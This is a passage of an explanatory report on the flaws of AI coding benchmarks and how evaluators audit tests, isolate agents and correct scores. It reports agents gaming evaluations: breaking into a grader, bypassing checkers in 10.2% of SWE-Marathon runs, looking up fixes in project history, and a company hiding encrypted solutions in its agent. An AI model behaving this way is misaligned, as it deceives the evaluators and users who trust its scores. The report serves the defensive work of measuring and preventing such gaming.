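Having a person attempt the task can expose more problems. METR's *Quality Assurance*, a guide for task writers in a now-paused bounty programme, calls for a tester who is skilled in the field, did not write the task and knows only its instructions. The tester works with the same files, software and restrictions as the AI agent, and notes how long each stage takes. The attempt shows whether the instructions are clear and whether any files are missing, and it produces a solution written independently of the reference. For instance, a tester who worked only from the Pylint issue would probably not have named a function "get_annotation", and the tests would have rejected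 the tester's code before any system attempted the task.

One attempt can miss such a fault. If the tests accept 70% of the correct solutions that people would write, one tester who solves the task correctly has a 30% chance of exposing the problem, and three who do so independently have a 66% chance. Even a single attempt at each of 500 tasks would take 3,500 hours of testers' time at seven hours a task, which is about how long GDPval's tasks take an expert.

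METR allows a shorter check for very long tasks. The tester reads the instructions, explores the files, describes a plan and may receive hints or part of the solution. For tasks that have been used before, such as an old homework assignment, METR asks the author to submit an invalid solution, a partly correct one and the best one available, and to confirm that each gets the expected score. Both shortcuts are less likely than a full test to produce a correct solution that the author didn't expect.

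Models can do some of this screening. Aggarwal and Hu used two model judges to look for overspecified tests, with only one call to each model per task. GPT-6.1 Sol alone wrongly flagged 18% of the sound tasks in their final test. Requiring Claude Opus 5.5 to agree reduced that to 4%. The pair still missed 22% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks that other researchers had repaired because their tests were too narrow.

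Evaluators can find tests that are too weak by looking for wrong solutions that pass. Fu and colleagues had AI agents try to pass their tasks dishonestly, while other agents looked for unfair demands. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) describes a similar search that found 12 ways around the checks before release. The maintainers closed them and tested the tasks again. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report results for BenchJack, an automated audit with repairs. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, it cut the share of tasks a system could pass without doing them from nearly 100% to under 10%. The lower figure counts only the weaknesses that the audit could still find, so a more capable system might find others.

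SWE-Marathon's later results show why searching for ways around the checker before release is not enough. Its maintainers reviewed the records of all 1,300 runs, and Fu and colleagues report that 10.2% contained a way around the checker. The verdicts alone could not have revealed this, because a successful bypass gets the same verdict as an honest pass, and an abandoned one the same as an honest failure.

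Tasks can also break after release. Version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark of work done by typing commands into a computer, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Nine relied on outside software or data that had changed. Eight gave too little time or computing power for at least one valid approach to finish reliably. A reference solution that passed at release can therefore fail a year later, so evaluators need to rerun it.

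### Answers within the system's reach

Hidden tests protect a score only if the AI being tested can't access them. In Incident-Arena, the agent works in a separate part of the system, without access to the checks or the grading data, and the checks run after it has stopped. In an earlier version, an agent exploited a flaw to break into the part that did the grading, and the team then had to address the flaw.

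Evaluators also need to keep the data for scoring apart from the data that a system uses to improve its work. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *AppSci-Bench*, asked models to build AI agents for business tasks such as checking invoices. The models could write their own tests and revise the agents against them, but the final score came from held-out tests with new data. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, scores rose by an average of 16.9 points on the model's own tests and 3.2 on the held-out tests. The models' own tests were often too easy, and half had at most about seven or eight examples. Using separate data kept most of the apparent gain out of the final score, although the model still fitted its work to weak tests.

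The best evidence on restricting access comes from Cursor, which made a coding tool and its own models. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reran SWE-Bench Pro after removing each project's history and blocking almost all web access.

| Model | Usual set-up | Restricted set-up | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
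| Claude Opus 4.6 | not given here | not given here | under 1 |

A model that reviewed the runs judged that Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63% of its successes, or about 55% of all tasks. Counting every lookup as a failure would have cut its score to about 32%, but it scored 73% when restrictions kept it from looking up fixes. If the restrictions affected only the tasks where it had looked up the fix, it still solved about three-quarters of them.

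Cursor had an interest in the result because it promotes its own private benchmark, but its model lost the most, which makes the finding more credible. The size of the effect is less certain. Gupta and colleagues found that Opus 4.6 lost almost 7 points when they removed only the later history, while Jain found a drop of less than 1 point when web access was also closed. Jain notes that the gaps depend on the prompts, and that models looked for fixes more often when told to work without stopping. Evaluators therefore can't apply another team's correction and have to make the comparison in their own set-up.

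How evaluators restrict web access also matters. The Center for AI Safety hid the history and blocked GitHub's sites, but warned that stronger models might find other routes. Jain and Fu's team instead blocked everything except a short list of permitted services. This removes the risk of forgetting to block a site, so the restriction fails only if a permitted service has the answer or gives a way around the block.

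Isolation makes the task less realistic, because programmers do look things up. Some of the drop in Jain's experiment could come from losing legitimate help, although Opus 4.6 did almost as well without it.

Strict limits can make a task impossible. *Permission Denied* (2026) describes a test of coding agents under security policies. The test's developers first run each reference solution under the strictest policy, and if it fails, they try to write another that obeys the rules. Without this check, failures on a task that forbids something it also requires would look like the agent's fault.

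Some safeguards keep more of the realism. Jain prefers tasks from private code, because agents can then use the web freely without finding the fix there. Fu and colleagues put new faults into public applications, so that no published repair exists. However, planted faults may differ from those that arise by accident. Evaluators who want to measure research as well as repair skills can run both set-ups and report two scores.

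### Mistakes that remain after the run

Some verdicts will be wrong however careful the preparation. Evaluators can estimate how many by having experts judge random samples of both passing and failing submissions.

Suppose a system passes 400 of 500 tasks, for a score of 80%. Experts review 80 of the passes and 40 of the failures.

| Checker's verdict | Submissions | Reviewed | Wrong verdicts found | Estimated correct submissions |
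|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 400 | 80 | 12 (15%) | 340 |
| Fail | 100 | 40 | 4 (10%) | 10 |

The corrected score is 350 out of 500, or 70%, with a margin of error of about 6 points from the random choice of submissions. The margin is about 7 points if the 500 tasks are a sample from a larger set of possible tasks. This method doesn't need error rates from another study, which may not hold for a different system. But it assumes the experts' judgements are correct, and disputed cases would widen the margin.

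Now suppose the experts review all 100 failures and none of the passes. They find the 10 correct submissions and raise the score to 82%, which is further from the true score than before. They miss every false acceptance because those submissions passed. Reviewing only failures also makes the tests seem mainly too strict, whether or not they are.

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered only tasks that o3 often failed, which limited its ability to find tests that accept wrong solutions. Around the same time, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* examined 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-Bench Pro with Claude's help, and reports that lenient tests were the most common problem. One task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supplied an email address. The review also found the opposite fault, where tests reject correct code. In one project, the code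 for "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of", and the tests required that mistake. The count is rough because no expert panel reviewed the tasks, but only a sample that included passes could have found both kinds of fault.

The same principle applies to repairing checks. The developers in *Permission Denied* review runs where an agent reached the goal but failed the check, and they allow themselves only to broaden a check. They also keep the original verdicts, which is useful because these repairs can raise a score but never lower it.

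Expert review is slow. In its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI had five engineers examine each of 286 flagged tasks, a total of 1,430 reviews. The engineers formed a view before reading the automated analysis to avoid being swayed by it. But they saw the reference solution, which may have made other solutions look less natural. For every flagged task, their most common verdict was that something was wrong with it.

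That result supports the automated filter's flags. Reviewing a small random sample of the 445 unflagged tasks would have shown how much the filter missed. If reviewers had checked 50 and found none broken, the broken share of the 445 would probably be below 6%.

Model judges are cheaper than engineers and can read every run, as they did for Cursor. But Fu and colleagues found that different models sometimes agreed poorly about whether an agent had tried to get around a check. A sensible compromise is to have a model read every run and have people review a random sample of both the runs it flagged and the runs it did not. Reviewing the unflagged runs shows how much the model misses.

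### Scores without a record

This work helps readers only if they can see it. Ganhotra (2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. Alongside the score, evaluators would publish how the benchmark was reviewed, what was removed, which unstated details the tests require, what they did about leaks and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they would report a second score for that part.

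Ganhotra gives the example of an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director has no way to know about the leaks and faulty tests behind that number. Companies often know about such problems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it noted evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score but still included the score in the headline results.

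A second score that leaves out flawed tasks can separate systems with the same full score. Suppose two systems each pass 400 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, and evaluators set aside the 82 that OpenAI's audit found flawed. If the first system passed 30 of those 82 and the second passed 60, the first scores 89% on the remaining 418 tasks and the second scores 81%. The second system may have remembered or guessed more of what the faulty tests required.

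Outsiders can't make this calculation with OpenAI's audits because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI didn't publish the verdict on each task. Evaluators would also have to choose the clean subset before they see the scores. If they look for flaws only in the tasks their own system failed, the subset will favour that system. A clean subset can be easier or narrower than the full set, so a higher score on it is not necessarily closer to the system's ability at the original job.

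Wu and colleagues suggest a similar record for individual bug fixes. It would include where the tests came from, whether the system saw them, what behaviour they cover, who or what supplied the expected results, whether the tests ran properly, how people settled disagreements, and what the checks cost. They have not yet tested whether two people would fill it in the same way or whether it saves reviewers effort.

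If an audit trail lists the details that hidden tests require, publishing it leaks those details, and later models may train on them. Ganhotra's rule makes this drawback hard to avoid. Evaluators could publish the list only when they retire a task, but that delays scrutiny until the score matters less. They could instead show it earlier to an independent auditor, but readers would then have to trust the auditor.

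### Private or public tasks

Evaluators face the same conflict over the tasks themselves. Private tasks are less likely to end up in training data or on a page that an agent can find, so OpenAI called for more privately written benchmarks after its audit of SWE-bench Verified. METR told its testers not to post anything about a task on the public web and to use AI tools only if the provider would not train on the data. Tasks are hard to keep private because evaluators have to show them to every system they test, which often means sending them to the company that made the system.

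Public tasks leak more easily, but anyone can find their faults. Many of the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 began with reports from users, and work by the Chinese developer Z.AI contributed to 11 of the 28. *Every benchmark is broken* had argued for letting anyone report a fault or submit a repair, as in open-source software, and had expressed hope for a version 2.1 that simply fixed the known problems.

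The repairs changed the agents' scores more than their rankings. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports that scores rose by up to 12 points, while the rankings of 19 agents before and after the repairs had a correlation of 0.958. Without outside reports, users might have continued to attribute the lower scores to weaknesses in the agents.

Public inspection can catch dishonest submissions as well as faulty tasks. According to Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update*, one company hid encrypted solutions inside its agent. The benchmark's automatic checks look for incorrect settings, and its maintainers say they also rely on the community to detect cheating afterwards.

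Outsiders can't check a company's internal benchmark. Ganhotra cites OpenAI's Expert-SWE, on which GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. OpenAI gave no results for other companies' models and did not describe the tasks or how it checked them. The gain may be real, but readers can't tell whether the tests are sound or whether OpenAI tuned its model to them.

Some benchmarks combine the two approaches. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* has a public set, a held-out set from open-source projects, and a private set from the code of startup companies. If a system does much better on the public tasks than on private ones of similar difficulty, leakage is a likely reason. For the two open-source sets, Scale also chose projects whose licences place strict conditions on reuse, hoping that developers would leave them out of training data. This legal deterrent did not stop agents from finding fixes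 in the project history.

Keeping tasks private doesn't improve their tests. Scale describes using the same process to turn code changes into tasks for both public and private projects. The faults that outsiders found in the public set may therefore also affect the private set, where outsiders can't look for them. An independent auditor with access to the private tasks could check for these faults, but would be one more party who might leak the tasks.

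### Stricter or looser tests

Evaluators can add tests when they find that wrong work passes, but the extra tests can also reject correct work. Whether they improve the score depends on the system.

Suppose new tests cut the false acceptance rate from 20% to 10% but raise the false rejection rate from 5% to 10%. The score of a system that really solves 30% of the tasks falls from 42.5% to 34%, closer to the truth, but the score of a system that really solves 90% falls from 87.5% to 82%, further from the truth. The old and new tests are equally inaccurate for a system that really solves two-thirds of the tasks. As systems improve, strict tests have fewer wrong submissions to catch and more correct ones to reject wrongly.

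The choice of safeguards also depends on how the score will be used. A company that plans to install code without reading it has reason to prefer strict tests, since a wrong patch that passes could do real damage. Someone who wants to know how fast systems are improving may care just as much about correct patches that fail the tests.

Evaluators can reduce the conflict by checking whether each change to the tests makes them reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. Added tests can be too strict even when their writers want to accept correct alternatives, as Yu and colleagues found with SWE-ABS. The review step that Yao and colleagues built into TestJack guards against this. Loosened tests can let wrong patches through, as in Aggarwal and Hu's control experiment. Evaluators could check any change quickly if they kept a collection of known wrong solutions and known correct ones written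 in different ways. They could build it from human testers' work, expert-reviewed submissions and wrong solutions found in earlier searches.

Another safeguard is to test results instead of methods. Incident-Arena's checker measures whether the application answers requests quickly and without errors, then restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts. This accepts repairs that the authors did not foresee. But the checker also fails an agent that changes a setting outside a permitted list, which happened in 448 of the 3,000 runs. Such limits make sense in a live system, where a careless change can break something else, but they are fair only if the agent could have known about them. Running the reference solution can't show whether the agent could have known, because the reference stays within the limits.

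Evaluators can also change the instructions instead of the tests. One Terminal-Bench task asked for a query written for PostgreSQL, a database system, while its tests expected the query language of another system, Spark. The maintainers rewrote the task so that both used PostgreSQL. The change did not weaken the evaluation, because the mismatch was never part of the skill being tested.

Adding missing details to the instructions is riskier. If the Pylint task gave the name "get_annotation", correct patches would no longer fail at the import, but the agent would also learn part of the design. SWE-Bench Pro supplies many such details in a list of requirements. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports that these lists often include things that no test checks, and Aggarwal and Hu still flagged 35% of the tasks as overspecified. Longer instructions therefore leave both kinds of error in place unless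 someone compares them with the tests line by line. They also make the task less like ordinary work, where requests are often vague.
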